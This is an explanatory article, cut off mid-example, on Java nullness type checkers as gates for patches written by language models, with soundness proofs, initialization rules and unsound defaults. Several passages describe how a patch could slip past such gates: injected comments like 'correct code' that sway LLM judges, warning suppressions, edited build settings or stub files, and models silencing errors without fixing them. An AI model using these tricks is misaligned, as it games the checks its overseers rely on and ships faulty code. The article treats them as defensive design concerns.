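# Nullness type checkers as gates for code patches written by language models

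## What a nullness checker is and how it could gate a patch

A nullness checker is a compile-time tool for Java. It tracks which references in a program may be null, meaning that they point to no object, and reports an error wherever the program might use such a reference as if it pointed to one. Java's own compiler does not do this. The checker runs alongside the compiler as an optional extra, and programmers call it a pluggable type checker because it adds rules to Java's type system without changing how the program runs. Uber has built one called NullAway, and Meta has built one called Nullsafe. Version 4.4.0 of the Checker Framework (2026), an open-source collection of pluggable type checkers, includes another, called the Nullness Checker. Its developers intend it to guarantee that, under stated conditions, a program with no reported errors will never crash by misusing null.

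Language models now write a good deal of the code that programmers merge into their projects. A nullness checker could help decide which of their patches (proposed changes to the source code) to accept. It could serve as a gate, an automatic step that accepts or rejects a patch before it enters the project. Part of the appeal is that the checker follows fixed rules and is not trained.

### Null references and the exception they cause

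Java has primitive types such as `int`, which hold plain values, and reference types such as `String`, which hold references to objects. Oracle's *Chapter 4. Types, Values, and Variables*, part of the Java language specification, allows a program to assign `null` to a variable of any reference type. A `String` variable may therefore hold a string or null, and its declaration looks the same either way. Some programmers intend the variable always to hold a string, while others use null as a meaningful value, but Java has no formal way to record which they meant. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, proposes adding one in its *JEP draft* (2023).

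An error occurs when the program dereferences the variable while it is null, that is, tries to use what the reference points to. Java throws a null pointer exception when a program calls a method on null, reads or writes a field of null, treats null as an array, or throws null as if it were an exception, according to OpenJDK's *Class NullPointerException*. The exception can arise almost anywhere in a program, so catching it and recovering is generally impractical, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 358*.

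It can also be unclear which code is at fault. In *Code verification*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Michael Ernst shows a method that calls `in.getF()` on its parameter `in`, and a caller that passes null. He says nobody can decide which of the two is wrong without a specification. The caller is wrong if the parameter must never be null; otherwise the method is wrong for not handling null. A nullness checker needs the same specification, which programmers supply by marking the source code with annotations.

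Java may eventually get its own nullness markers, with `String!` for a type that excludes null and `String?` for one that includes it. The proposal is still a draft, and Inside Java Newscast's *Java's Plans for 2026* gave the markers no chance of reaching Java's main line of development that year. They would be less strict than a nullness checker, since under the draft an unhandled null usually causes a compiler warning and rarely an error.

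### Two qualifiers and two rules

The two main annotations are `@Nullable` and `@NonNull`. A reference of type `@Nullable Person` may point to a person or be null. A reference of type `@NonNull Person` always points to a person. Ernst teaches students to think of a type as a set of values, and on that view the relation between the two is simple:

values(`@Nullable T`) = values(`@NonNull T`) ∪ {null}

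Every value of type `@NonNull T` is also a value of type `@Nullable T`, so `@NonNull T` is a subtype of `@Nullable T`. A program may therefore supply a non-null value where a nullable one is accepted, but not a nullable value where a non-null one is required.

The checker's work comes down to two rules, which Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, give in much this form:

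1. The dereference rule: a program must not dereference an expression that may be null, unless it has first checked for null.
2. The flow rule: a value that may be null must not flow into a location whose type is non-null. Assigning a variable, passing an argument and returning a result all count as flow.

Each rule depends on the other. The dereference rule lets a program use a `@NonNull` expression without testing it for null, which is safe only because the flow rule keeps null out of every `@NonNull` location. Java sets every new reference field to null, so the checker also reports any non-null field that a constructor fails to set. Eclipse's *Null Analysis*, the documentation for a different tool, gives the same basic rules and states the same guarantee for a fully annotated program, so more than one tool uses this scheme.

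The checker treats a type with no annotation as `@NonNull` in most places, which is the opposite of Java's convention. Ernst gives two reasons for this default. Programmers write fewer annotations, and they must explicitly mark the dangerous case, where a value may be null. Local variables are the main exception. The checker initially treats each one as possibly null, then infers a more precise type from the values assigned to it, so programmers seldom need to annotate anything inside a method body.

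The checker also takes account of tests in the code. Programmers call this refinement:

```java
void greet(@Nullable Person p) {
    if (p != null) {
        p.email();    // accepted: p is non-null here
    }
    p.email();        // error: p may be null here
}
```

Inside the `if`, the checker treats `p` as `@NonNull`, however it was declared. A refinement lasts until the value might change. An assignment can end it. If the value is in a field, a call to another method can also end it, because that method might set the field to null. A method call cannot reassign the caller's local variables, so copying the field into a local variable and testing that variable instead avoids the problem.

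Checking is also modular. When the checker examines a method, it reads the annotated signatures of the methods called there, but not their bodies. This keeps the analysis fast and lets a team check part of a program, but the checker cannot use any fact that appears only in another method's body.

### Soundness and false positives

A checker is sound if it misses no error of the kind it covers, as long as its stated conditions hold. The Nullness Checker covers null pointer exceptions. Its conditions include running it on every part of the program and getting no warnings, and its developers document some default settings that relax the guarantee. Determining whether the two rules exclude null pointer exceptions requires a mathematical proof.

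Soundness does not rule out false positives, which are errors on code that can never fail at run time in the way reported. A tool that rejected every program would be perfectly sound. Karimipour and colleagues give a more realistic case, which in outline looks like this:

```java
@Nullable Session session;

void handle() {
    if (check()) {
        session.refresh();    // error: session may be null
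    }
}

boolean check() {
    return session != null;
}
```

Anyone who reads both methods can see that `session` is non-null when `refresh` runs, assuming no other thread interferes. The checker works modularly, so it uses only the signature `boolean check()`, which contains no information about `session`. The programmer can add the missing information with the annotation `@EnsuresNonNullIf`, which states that `session` is non-null if `check` returns `true`. Some facts are too complicated for any available annotation to express.

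Ernst contrasts this approach, verification, with bug-finding, in which a tool looks for some errors with little effort and its designers accept that it will miss others. He considers neither better in general. If a sound checker used as a gate accepts a patch, and the checker's conditions hold, the patched program has no null pointer exceptions of the kind covered. A rejection means only that the checker could not prove the code safe, so it will reject some patches that are fine.

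### A patch that fails the check

Suppose that a project contains a small directory of people (import lines omitted):

```java
class Person {
    private final String email;
    Person(String email) { this.email = email; }
    String email() { return email; }
}

class Directory {
    private final Map<String, Person> people = new HashMap<>();

    @Nullable Person find(String id) {
        return people.get(id);
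    }
}
```

Looking up a missing key in a Java map gives null, so `find` returns `@Nullable Person`. Somebody asks a language model for a method that returns a person's email address, and the model proposes adding this to `Directory`:

```java
    String emailOf(String id) {
        return find(id).email();
    }
```

The Java compiler accepts the new method, which works for every id in the directory but throws a null pointer exception for any other id.

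The argument `id` has type `@NonNull String` by default and `find` expects a `@NonNull String`, so passing it satisfies the flow rule. The call `find(id)` has type `@Nullable Person`, as declared in the signature of `find`. Calling `.email()` on that result without checking it for null breaks the dereference rule. The return value satisfies the flow rule because `email()` returns a non-null `String`, which matches the declared return type of `emailOf`. The checker therefore reports a single error, with the key `dereference.of.nullable` and a message about the "dereference of possibly-null reference" `find(id)`.

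An obvious repair does not work:

```java
        if (find(id) != null) {
            return find(id).email();    // still an error
        }
```

The `if` tests the result of one call and the next line uses the result of another. Nothing in the signature of `find` rules out a person on the first call and null on the second. If `find` really does give the same answer every time and changes nothing, a programmer can declare as much with the annotation `@Pure`, and the checker will then carry the test over to the second call. It is simpler to call `find` once and keep the result:

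```java
    @Nullable String emailOf(String id) {
        Person p = find(id);
        if (p == null) {
            return null;
        }
        return p.email();
    }
```

This version passes. Execution reaches the last line only if `p` is non-null, so the checker refines its type and accepts the dereference. The return type also had to change, because `return null` would have broken the flow rule if the type were still `String`. Every caller of `emailOf` now has to handle a missing address. The checker would also have accepted a patch that returned an empty string and kept the original return type, since neither rule checks which behavior the project's users would want.

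### The gate, step by step

With the checker placed between the model and the project, the procedure runs like this:

1. The model receives a task and proposes a patch.
2. A build server applies the patch to a copy of the project and compiles the result with the checker switched on, by giving the compiler the option `-processor org.checkerframework.checker.nullness.NullnessChecker`.
3. If the checker reports an error, the compilation fails. The gate then either discards the patch or sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.
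4. If the checker reports nothing, the patch moves on to the project's other hurdles, usually tests and review by a person.

The model may need several rounds of feedback even if it fixes every reported error. The compiler stops some time after the first error, and the checker omits some later warnings that share a cause with one it has already given. Fixing the first batch can therefore reveal new errors, so the gate has to run the full check again on each revised patch.

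Pipelines roughly like this already exist. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system in which a model fixes test failures using static analysis (examining code without running it) and test results. A language model acting as judge then predicts whether a human engineer would accept each patch, and the system discards the patches it judges unacceptable.

### Tests and learned judges

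Tests run the program on chosen inputs. The model's first version of `emailOf` passes a test that looks up somebody in the directory, and only a test with an unknown id exposes the fault. The checker accounts for all possible executions by over-estimating which values each expression can have. However, tests can find errors that the checker misses. If `emailOf` returned the wrong person's address, an ordinary test could catch it, but the code would still satisfy both nullness rules.

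A learned judge is a language model used to assess patches. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey, describes growing use of such judges, including on patches meant to fix static analysers' warnings. Unlike a type rule, a judge can assess whether a patch suits the task or repairs the underlying cause. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing a bug, often because the patch left the root cause in place. Some rejections were clearly mistakes, including five whose explanations mentioned compilation errors even though the patches had already passed their tests.

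LLM judges also accept bad code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 37% of the wrong acceptances came from bugs that the model had failed to notice, such as a missing null check that the task description had explicitly requested. A nullness checker would report the missing check if the code later dereferenced the value and the annotations marked it as nullable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which models over-criticise correct code and defend wrong decisions with persuasive explanations, and reports that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

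Text that has no effect on the program can also change a judge's verdict, which is more worrying for a gate. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed all the comments. Inserting the comment "correct code" at the top of the incorrect Java solutions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on them from 63.3% to 51.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.8% to 65.5%.

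Those are old models, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether code contained security vulnerabilities, and varied only the surrounding text. One prompt opened with the benefits of correctly identifying safe code, and another with the damage a missed vulnerability can do. On vulnerable Java code, GPT 5.2's detection rate was 28 percentage points higher with the second opening. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 19 points higher when the prompt said an earlier automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it said the analysis had marked the code safe. For GPT 5.2, the rate was about 10 points lower, so even the direction of the bias is unpredictable. The effects may differ in size when models look for null errors, which is a different task.

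### What fixed rules buy

A nullness checker can't be influenced this way, because the compiler discards comments and the checker never receives the patch's description. If a model wrote a long, confident comment above `emailOf` saying that every caller guarantees a valid id, the checker would still report the same error. Checking the same code with the same version of the tool and the same settings should also give the same result each time, so a programmer who doubts a rejection can reproduce it and trace it to a particular rule. A patch can still affect the outcome by including suppressions such as `@SuppressWarnings("nullness")`, which tell the checker not to report an error. These suppressions have a documented, fixed form, so a second automatic step can search for them.

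Fixed rules do not stop a model from writing the easiest patch that satisfies them. Karimipour and colleagues observed that models often take "the path of least resistance", removing the checker's error without fixing the underlying problem.

The result also depends on which files and settings the checker receives. Without the `-processor` option or an equivalent configuration file, the checker does not run. The `-Awarns` option turns the checker's errors into warnings, so a gate that looks only at whether the build succeeded would let those errors through. Since the build configuration is usually part of the project, a patch can change it, and a careful team would keep the gate's settings where the model cannot edit them.

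A gate that recompiles only the changed files can miss errors that a patch causes in other files. Suppose that another class, `Mailer`, calls `emailOf(id).trim()`, and that a later patch changes the return type of `emailOf` from `String` to `@Nullable String`. `Directory` still passes the check, but `Mailer`, which the patch didn't change, now contains an error. The checker examines only the files that the compiler processes in that run, so the gate would accept the patch, and `Mailer` would throw a null pointer exception the first time it looked up an unknown id.

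## What soundness proofs for nullness types establish

Suppose the gate checks every file, including `Mailer`, and the checker reports nothing. Researchers have proved that such a program never misuses null, but only for model languages far smaller than Java.

### The theorem

Summers and Müller (2011), in *Freedom Before Commitment*, write `C!` for the type of a non-null reference to an object of class `C`, and `C?` for the type of a reference that may be null. These correspond to `@NonNull C` and `@Nullable C`. The notation ⊢ e : C! means that the type rules give the expression e the type `C!`. The central claim is then:

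If ⊢ e : C! and e →* v, then v ≠ null.

Here →* stands for any number of evaluation steps, and v for the resulting value. In words, an expression of non-null type never evaluates to null, so, given the dereference rule, no dereference in a checked program can fail.

According to Karimipour and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that the program properly initializes the fields of its objects and that the checker has covered all of the code. The basic proof doesn't establish either condition, and much of the later research examines what happens when they don't hold.

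Nullness types rest on a general theory of type qualifiers that Jeffrey Foster, Manuel Fähndrich and Alexander Aiken published in 1999. A type qualifier is a mark that makes an ordinary type more specific, such as `const` in C, which marks data that the program must not modify. Each qualifier creates a subtype relation, and the ordinary type rules carry qualifiers along as values flow through the program. The designer of a qualifier only has to add the rule that gives it meaning, which for nullness is the dereference rule. In 2003 Fähndrich and Rustan Leino worked out non-null types for an object-oriented language.

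### Progress and preservation

A calculus is a small language with just enough features to raise the problem being studied. The one below has objects with fields but no constructors, and every object is created with all its fields set. An expression can be a variable, `null`, a field read, a field write or a null test. *A simple blame calculus for explicit nulls* (Lhoták and Wadler, 2025) writes the null test as `case e of { null → e₁ ; x → e₂ }`. If `e` evaluates to null, the program continues with `e₁`. Otherwise it names the value `x` and continues with `e₂`. The Java equivalent is an `if` test on a local variable.

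In the rules, Γ lists the types of the variables in scope, and S ≤ T means that S is a subtype of T. In particular, C! ≤ C?.

```
Null          Γ ⊢ null : C?

Subtype       if    Γ ⊢ e : S  and  S ≤ T
              then  Γ ⊢ e : T

Dereference   if    Γ ⊢ e : C!  and field f of class C has type T
              then  Γ ⊢ e.f : T

Assignment    if    Γ ⊢ e₁ : C!  and field f of class C has type T
              and   Γ ⊢ e₂ : T
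              then  Γ ⊢ (e₁.f = e₂) : T

Null test     if    Γ ⊢ e : C?  and  Γ ⊢ e₁ : T
              and   Γ, x : C! ⊢ e₂ : T
              then  Γ ⊢ case e of { null → e₁ ; x → e₂ } : T
```

The heap, the part of memory that holds objects, is *good* if every field contains a value of its type, so that no non-null field contains null. The proof follows a method that Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen set out in 1994 and has two halves.

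Progress means that if the heap is good and ⊢ e : T, then either e is a value or evaluation can take another step. In this calculus, evaluation gets stuck only when it tries to read or write a field of null. The dereference and assignment rules both require the object to have type `C!`. The null rule gives `null` only the type `C?`, and the subtype rule can't turn `C?` into `C!`. So the object can't be null, and evaluation can take another step.

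**Preservation.** If the heap is good, ⊢ e : T, and evaluation takes a step, then the new expression still has type T and the heap is still good. The proof goes through the kinds of step:

- Reading a field produces a value of the field's type, because the heap is good.
- Writing a field stores a value of the field's type, because the assignment rule demands one, so the heap stays good.
- A null test that finds null moves to `e₁`, which has type T. A null test that finds an object puts that object in place of `x` in `e₂`. The rule checked `e₂` on the assumption that `x` has type `C!`, and the object does have that type.

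Progress means that a well-typed program in a good heap can take a step, and preservation means that the result is again well typed in a good heap. This repeats for as long as the program runs, so it never reaches a null dereference. If an expression of type `C!` finishes with a value, that value also has type `C!` by preservation, so it cannot be null.

Lhoták and Wadler prove both halves for a calculus that has functions instead of objects, so calling a null function represents dereferencing null. They checked the proofs with Coq, a program that verifies every step.

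### Why construction is the hard case

Java breaks the assumption that objects start life with their fields set, since reference fields contain null until the constructor sets them. Here is a version of `Person` with a second field:

```java
class Person {
    private final String email;
    private final String label;

    Person(String email) {
        this.label = makeLabel();    // runs before email has a value
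        this.email = email;
    }

    String makeLabel() {
        return "<" + email.trim() + ">";    // throws: email is null here
    }
}
```

Java's compiler accepts this class, and so do the two nullness rules on their own. The field `email` has a non-null type, so `makeLabel` may dereference it, and the constructor sets both fields before it ends. Yet every call to `new Person(...)` throws a null pointer exception. The proof fails because the heap doesn't meet the definition of a good heap while the constructor runs. A non-null field contains null, so reading it gives a value that doesn't have the field's type.

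An object escapes when its constructor exposes it to other code before all its fields are set, by calling a method on it, passing it as an argument or storing it somewhere. Inheritance makes escapes hard to see because each class can look correct by itself. *A Type-and-Effect System for Object Initialization* (2020) gives a Scala example in which a class `AbstractFile` sets a field by calling its abstract method `name`. The subclass `RemoteFile` implements `name` by reading a field of its own, which is still unset because the superclass initializes first.

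Banning escapes would reject much working code. Summers and Müller point out that Java's `LinkedList` calls a method from its constructor to add the initial elements. Fähndrich and Leino's 2003 system instead marked references to unfinished objects as "raw". A method could accept a raw object if its signature declared the parameter raw, but it could not then assume that the object's non-null fields held non-null values. Hubert and colleagues later formalized this system and proved it sound, according to *A Non-Null Annotation Inferencer for Java Bytecode* (2010). But the system doesn't let a program store a raw reference in any field, so two objects can't refer to each other through non-null fields.

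### How "Freedom Before Commitment" closes the hole

Summers and Müller add a second mark to each reference type, which tracks whether the object is ready for use. The Checker Framework uses the same three categories under different names:

| Summers and Müller | Checker Framework | What the reference may point to |
|---|---|---|
| committed | `@Initialized` | a fully initialized object |
| free | `@UnderInitialization` | an object still under initialization |
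| unclassified | `@UnknownInitialization` | either |

Committed and free are both subtypes of unclassified, but neither is a subtype of the other. Almost every reference in a program is committed, so committed is the default, except for `this` inside a constructor, which is free.

Two rules use the new marks. Reading `x.f` gives a non-null result only if `f` has a non-null type and `x` is committed. A program may store `y` in a field of `x` only if `x` is free or `y` is committed, so an unfinished object can never be stored in a finished one. A constructor must still set every non-null field.

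The faulty `Person` then fails the check:

1. Inside the constructor, `this` is free.
2. The method `makeLabel` expects a committed receiver, by default. Free is not a subtype of committed, so the call is an error.
3. A programmer might try to fix this by declaring that `makeLabel` accepts an unfinished object, which in the Checker Framework looks like `String makeLabel(@UnderInitialization Person this)`. The call is now legal.
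4. Inside `makeLabel`, however, `email` now comes from a free object, so its type is possibly null, and `email.trim()` breaks the dereference rule.

Computing the label from the constructor's parameter, with `this.label = "<" + email.trim() + ">"`, passes.

What remains is to decide when a free object becomes committed. The obvious answer, at the end of its own constructor, is wrong. Suppose that `Directory` creates an index that refers back to it:

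```java
class Directory {
    Index index;
    Directory() { this.index = new Index(this); }
}

class Index {
    Directory owner;
    Index(@UnderInitialization Directory owner) { this.owner = owner; }
}
```

When the `Index` constructor ends, both new objects exist, but the directory's `index` field is still null. If the index counted as committed at that point, the program could read `index.owner.index` and get null, even though every type along that path is non-null.

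Summers and Müller therefore use the arguments of a `new` expression to decide whether its result is committed. If every argument is committed, all the objects created during the expression become committed together when it finishes. If some argument is free or unclassified, the result stays free. So `new Index(this)` gives a free object, because `this` is free, and the program may store it in the free directory. `new Directory()` has no arguments, so the directory and the index both become committed when it finishes.

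This is safe because the constructors run by such a `new` expression can reach only two groups of objects: those reachable from the arguments, which are already initialized, and those created during the expression. By the end, the constructors have set the non-null fields of all the new objects. Those fields can point only to objects in the two groups, so every object reachable from the new ones is initialized too. No free reference to any of them remains, because the constructors' local variables are gone and the older objects are committed, so the program can't have stored free references in them.

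The formal theorem concerns a statement s that runs from start to finish:

If a heap h and stack σ are well-formed under Γ and Δ, and a statement s type-checks under Γ and Δ to produce Δ′ and Σ, then running s from h and σ in the ok state has one of two results when it finishes. Either it ends in a cast exception, or its outcome is ok and the resulting heap h′ and stack σ′ are well-formed under Γ and Δ′.

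The heap is h, and σ holds the values of the local variables. Δ lists the variables that already have a value, and Σ lists the fields of `this` that the statement s is certain to set. The outcome ε is ok, a null dereference or a failed cast. The theorem states that a well-typed statement, started in a good state, ends in a good state without a null dereference, unless a cast fails first. In a good state, every object reachable from a committed variable has its non-null fields set, and no object that a free variable refers to is reachable from a committed variable.

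Direct induction isn't strong enough to prove this, so Summers and Müller prove nine other properties with it. One is that a non-null field, once set, never goes back to null. Another is that any object created while a statement runs has all its non-null fields set by the time the statement ends.

They also built the system into the compiler for Spec#, an extension of C#, and tried it on about 61,000 lines of existing code. The compiler gave 170 warnings. Adding 121 annotations removed all but four, and moving some code out of a constructor would fix those. This suggests that the strict treatment of constructors requires few changes to code that already has non-null annotations.

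Summers and Müller's calculus has no `if` statement, and they leave null tests to a separate analysis that their proof does not cover. Lhoták and Wadler's proof covers null tests but not object construction.

### Checked code next to unchecked code

The other assumption was that the checker has checked the whole program. Most Java projects call libraries that nobody has checked for nullness, and other code may call the checked part. If an unchecked class runs `new Person(null)`, a non-null field will contain null, and the exception may occur much later, inside a checked method that is itself correct.

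Nieto, Rapoport and colleagues (2020), in *Blame for Null*, study the same situation between two languages. Unlike Java, Scala can record in its types which references may be null. In their example, a Scala method takes a non-null string and returns its length. Java allows code to pass null to this method, which causes an exception inside the Scala method. Nieto and colleagues set out to prove that the Java side is always at fault.

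The calculus puts a cast at every point where a value crosses from one side to the other, and gives each cast a label, p. If the cast leads to a failure, the calculus blames p when the value inside the cast did not match its new type, for instance because the value was null and the type excluded null. It blames the complement, written p̄, when the surrounding code misused the value.

In general, no one can tell whether a function will satisfy the type it is cast to until it runs, so the calculus delays the check until the program calls the function. The cast then splits into one cast on the argument and another on the result. The argument's cast carries the complementary label because the surrounding code supplies the argument.

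Their main theorem covers both directions of traffic:

- When explicit code (the Scala side) imports a value from implicit code (the Java side), the cast can fail only by blaming the value, which came from the implicit side.
- When implicit code imports a value from explicit code, the cast can fail only by blaming the surrounding code, which is again on the implicit side.
- Casts that stay within explicit code never get the blame.

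Nieto and colleagues sum this up as "explicitly nullable programs can't be blamed", and they verified all of it in Coq. Lhoták and Wadler reach the same conclusion with a simpler calculus that, unlike the earlier one, lets code on one side use variables that belong to the other.

For somebody running a gate, this result is useful mainly for diagnosis. It locates the mistake on the unchecked side, though the exception can still occur, even in checked code. This depends on the theorem's assumption that every reference arriving from the implicit side gets a possibly-null type. Nieto and colleagues note that Kotlin and Scala relax this requirement for convenience, and the Checker Framework is similarly lenient by default with libraries that have no annotations. If a checker assumes that a library method returns a non-null value, the fault may lie in that assumption.

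### Null and Java's own type system

A nullness checker refines Java's types, and so relies on them. If a variable has type `@NonNull Person`, the checker is meant to guarantee the `@NonNull` part and Java's type system the `Person` part. Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, showed that Java's type system can fail to guarantee its part, and that null is the reason.

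Their first program, with the names changed, works like this:

```java
class Coercion {
    static class Between<Hi, Lo extends Hi> {}

    static class Lifter<Hi> {
        <Lo extends Hi> Hi lift(Between<Hi, Lo> proof, Lo value) {
            return value;
        }
    }

    static <T, U> U coerce(T value) {
        Between<U, ? super T> proof = null;
        return new Lifter<U>().lift(proof, value);
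    }
}
```

The method `coerce` turns a value of any type `T` into a value of any type `U`, with no cast in the source. It relies on the type `Between<U, ? super T>`, where `?` stands for some unknown type `X` and `super T` means that `T` is a subtype of `X`. The declaration of `Between` requires its second type to be a subtype of its first, so `X` must be a subtype of `U`. The compiler therefore accepts a `T` as a `U`, because `T` ≤ `X` ≤ `U`.

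That reasoning would be correct if `proof` had to be an object, because nobody can create an object of this type unless T is a subtype of U. But null belongs to every reference type in Java, including types that no object could have. Calling `Coercion.<Integer, String>coerce(0)` makes the compiler treat the number 0 as a string. The Java virtual machine then detects the mismatch at run time and throws a class cast exception.

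Amin and Tate compiled their version with a Java 8 compiler. Two other compilers rejected it only because they solved the type constraints in a different order, and they accepted a variant. Another variant never mentions `null` and instead uses the same initialization hole as before, reading a `final` field before the constructor has set it.

A nullness checker takes null out of most types, so with the default annotations its flow rule forbids `proof = null`. But a programmer can declare `proof` and the matching parameter as `@Nullable`. Both nullness rules are then satisfied, because nothing dereferences `proof`, and Java's compiler makes the same false inference as before. The Checker Framework's test program *Figure3NC.java* adds these annotations to one of Amin and Tate's variants. According to its opening comment, the program passes the Nullness Checker and still fails with a class cast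 exception.

A nullness checker's guarantee doesn't cover class cast exceptions, so the program doesn't contradict it. The program does undermine the proof, which assumes that subtyping is reliable. In principle, the same trick might turn a `@Nullable String` into a `@NonNull String`. The virtual machine wouldn't detect the change, since both are strings at run time, and the result would be an ordinary null pointer exception. This remains a conjecture, because the test program shows only a mismatch between classes.

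The trick is a minor practical danger to a gate. It needs an odd combination of generic types that nobody is likely to write by accident, and a model could bypass the checker much more easily with a suppression.

Java had contained the flaw for 12 years, and in that time researchers published many formal models of the language and proved a number of them sound. Amin and Tate trace the oversight to Featherweight Java, an influential calculus that left out null to keep the proofs short. Later researchers added generic types and wildcards to it, but not null. Amin and Tate think machine-checked proofs would not have helped, because the models left out null.

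### From a calculus to a tool

No machine-checked proof of the Checker Framework's implementation appears to exist. The published proofs cover calculi that share its main ideas, and turning a calculus into a working tool can introduce errors at several points.

A soundness proof can rest on faulty definitions. Kogtenkov (2021), in *A sound formalization of void safety*, rebuilt Summers and Müller's system in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and found definitions that needed repair. The original assumed that the set of memory addresses is finite and that the program can always find an unused address for a new object. These assumptions contradict each other, so any statement could be proved from them. Another definition did not allow objects without fields. Both flaws are in the model of memory rather than the type rules, and both have straightforward fixes. Kabir, Li and Lhoták (2020) added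 independent support with a machine-checked proof for a related initialization system in a calculus for Scala.

A more serious gap can open when someone implements a sound design. Before Summers and Müller, Fähndrich and Songtao Xia had designed "delayed types", which handle object construction soundly but need complicated annotations. They simplified the system to make it usable when they built it into the Spec# compiler. Inside a method, the simplified version assumed that all the arguments still under construction would be finished at the same moment, but it never checked this where the method was called. Summers and Müller give a short constructor that the compiler accepted and that throws a null pointer exception.

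The Checker Framework differs from the calculus. Summers and Müller keep `this` free until the whole `new` expression ends, because a subclass may still have fields to set. The Checker Framework can record partial initialization. For example, `@UnderInitialization(Person.class)` means that the fields of `Person` and its superclasses are set, but a subclass's fields may not be. That lets a constructor call more methods, but Summers and Müller deliberately left such types out of their system, so their theorem does not cover them. They also forbid casts that change an object's initialization status, whereas the Checker Framework's manual lists the cast `(@Initialized Date) beingConstructed` as an example of where to write annotations.

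The language being checked also makes a soundness proof difficult. Hubert and colleagues proved their analysis sound for a fairly high-level language, then found that language "too far" from the Java bytecode their tool had to process. Full Java is harder still, because a nullness checker has to handle both null and generic types in almost every file, and in 2016 Amin and Tate knew of no formal model that combined them. A proof about the tool would also need to cover its treatment of arrays, static fields, threads and library annotations, some of which is knowingly unsound by default. The proof would need regular updates too, since the developers publish a new release every month.

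## The conditions on the Checker Framework's guarantee

The Checker Framework manual states the Nullness Checker's guarantee in two forms. In the stronger form, if the checker issues no warnings for a program, then "running that program will never throw a null pointer exception". The more careful form rules out only exceptions "caused by misuse of null in checked code". The restriction to checked code matters to anyone running a gate, because almost every Java program also runs unchecked code.

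In both forms, the guarantee is that an expression of non-null type in a Java program never evaluates to null. Researchers have proved this only for small calculi. The guarantee applies only if somebody runs the checker on every part of the program and it issues no warnings.

Meeting the first condition takes time. Running a checker makes compilation 2 to 10 times slower, a slowdown the developers say is probably the worst thing about the tool. They suggest recompiling only what has changed, or running the checker periodically. A gate that recompiles less than the whole program has to follow dependencies correctly, or it will miss errors like the one in `Mailer`.

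The second condition rules out leaving a backlog of old errors in place and accepting any patch that adds no new ones. Suppose that an old class, `Importer`, contains the call `new Person(null)`, which the checker reports but nobody has fixed. A patch then adds a method to `Person` that calls `email.trim()`. The checker reports no new errors, because `email` has a non-null type, but the method throws a null pointer exception for every person that `Importer` creates.

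### Code the checker trusts

Even when a team checks all of its own code, the checker cannot verify some of the code that the team's code calls. It still checks each call, but it relies on the annotations in the called method's signature without verifying the body.

The checker can't verify the bodies of native methods, because they aren't written in Java. For example, `Class.isArray()` is native, so the checker relies on its annotation, which states that `getComponentType()` returns a non-null result whenever `isArray()` returns true. The checker also can't verify code that frameworks such as Spring and MyBatis generate while the program runs, because that code never goes through the compiler. A programmer using MyBatis might declare an interface method `Person load(String id)` and leave MyBatis to supply a body that queries a database. If that body returns null for a missing row, the signature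 is wrong and the checker can't detect the error.

A team can also exclude its own files. With the option `-AskipFiles=/build/generated/`, for instance, the checker reports nothing in that directory, but it still checks how other files use the classes there.

Compiled libraries are the largest body of trusted code. If a library's maintainers ran the checker when they compiled it, the compiled files contain a nullness annotation for every type, and the checker has verified those annotations unless somebody suppressed a warning. Otherwise the files contain only the annotations that programmers wrote by hand, often none. By default, the checker then fills the gaps as it would in source code, with `@NonNull`:

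```java
Geocoder geo = new Geocoder();        // from a library with no annotations
geo.lookup("12 Mill Lane").trim();    // accepted; throws if lookup returns null
```

The option `-AuseConservativeDefaultsForUncheckedCode=bytecode` makes the checker treat the result of `lookup` as possibly null, so it rejects the second line. It treats the result of every other unannotated library method the same way, including the many that never return null, and the developers expect a lot of false positives. The option also treats library fields as nullable, so a program can still store null in a library's public field without an error.

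This option is easy to get wrong for two reasons. The manual elsewhere describes the checker as conservative about unannotated libraries, which is true only if the option is on. The manual's instructions for annotating a library also set the option to `source,bytecode`, and `source` turns off all warnings in any class that lacks the annotation `@AnnotatedFor`. If a gate's owner copied that setting, a model could add a new class without the annotation, and the checker would report nothing in it.

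### Stub files

A better remedy for an unannotated library is to supply the missing annotations. The developers publish annotated versions of a few libraries, including Guava and Commons IO. For others, a programmer can write a stub file, which contains the library's signatures without the method bodies:

```java
package com.example.geo;

import org.checkerframework.checker.nullness.qual.Nullable;

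class Geocoder {
    @Nullable String lookup(String address);
}
```

The team passes the stub file to the checker with the option `-Astubs`. If the stub file conflicts with a compiled library, the checker uses the stub file. If the checker is compiling the class from source, it ignores the stub file unless the team adds `-AmergeStubsWithSource`.

Mistakes in stub files are easy to miss. Without the import line in the example, the checker would silently ignore `@Nullable` and again treat the result of `lookup` as non-null. A syntax error can make it silently ignore the entire file. The developers recommend copying a new stub file to one with the extension `.java` and running the checker on that, which exposes both kinds of mistake. The option `-AstubDebug` prints a message about each annotation the checker doesn't recognize.

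Java's standard library, the JDK, gets its annotations the same way. The developers maintain an annotated copy, which the checker reads as a stub file. Where an annotation can't express the exact rule, they choose the safer annotation. For example, many collections accept `names.contains(null)`, but `ConcurrentHashMap` throws a null pointer exception for it, so the annotated JDK forbids passing null to `contains` for all collections. A team's stub file overrides the JDK's annotations, and nothing stops the team from writing a false annotation to silence an error. A gate's stub files therefore belong with its other settings, where the model can't edit them.

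### Arrays and casts

The developers have made the default settings unsound in several places, because a sound analysis would reject too much correct code. Two of these places involve arrays.

Java treats an array of strings as a kind of array of objects, and programmers call such arrays covariant. By default the checker does the same with nullness, so it accepts a `String[]` where a method expects a `@Nullable String[]`:

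```java
void blank(@Nullable String[] slots) {
    slots[0] = null;
}

void run() {
    String[] names = {"Ada"};
    blank(names);          // accepted
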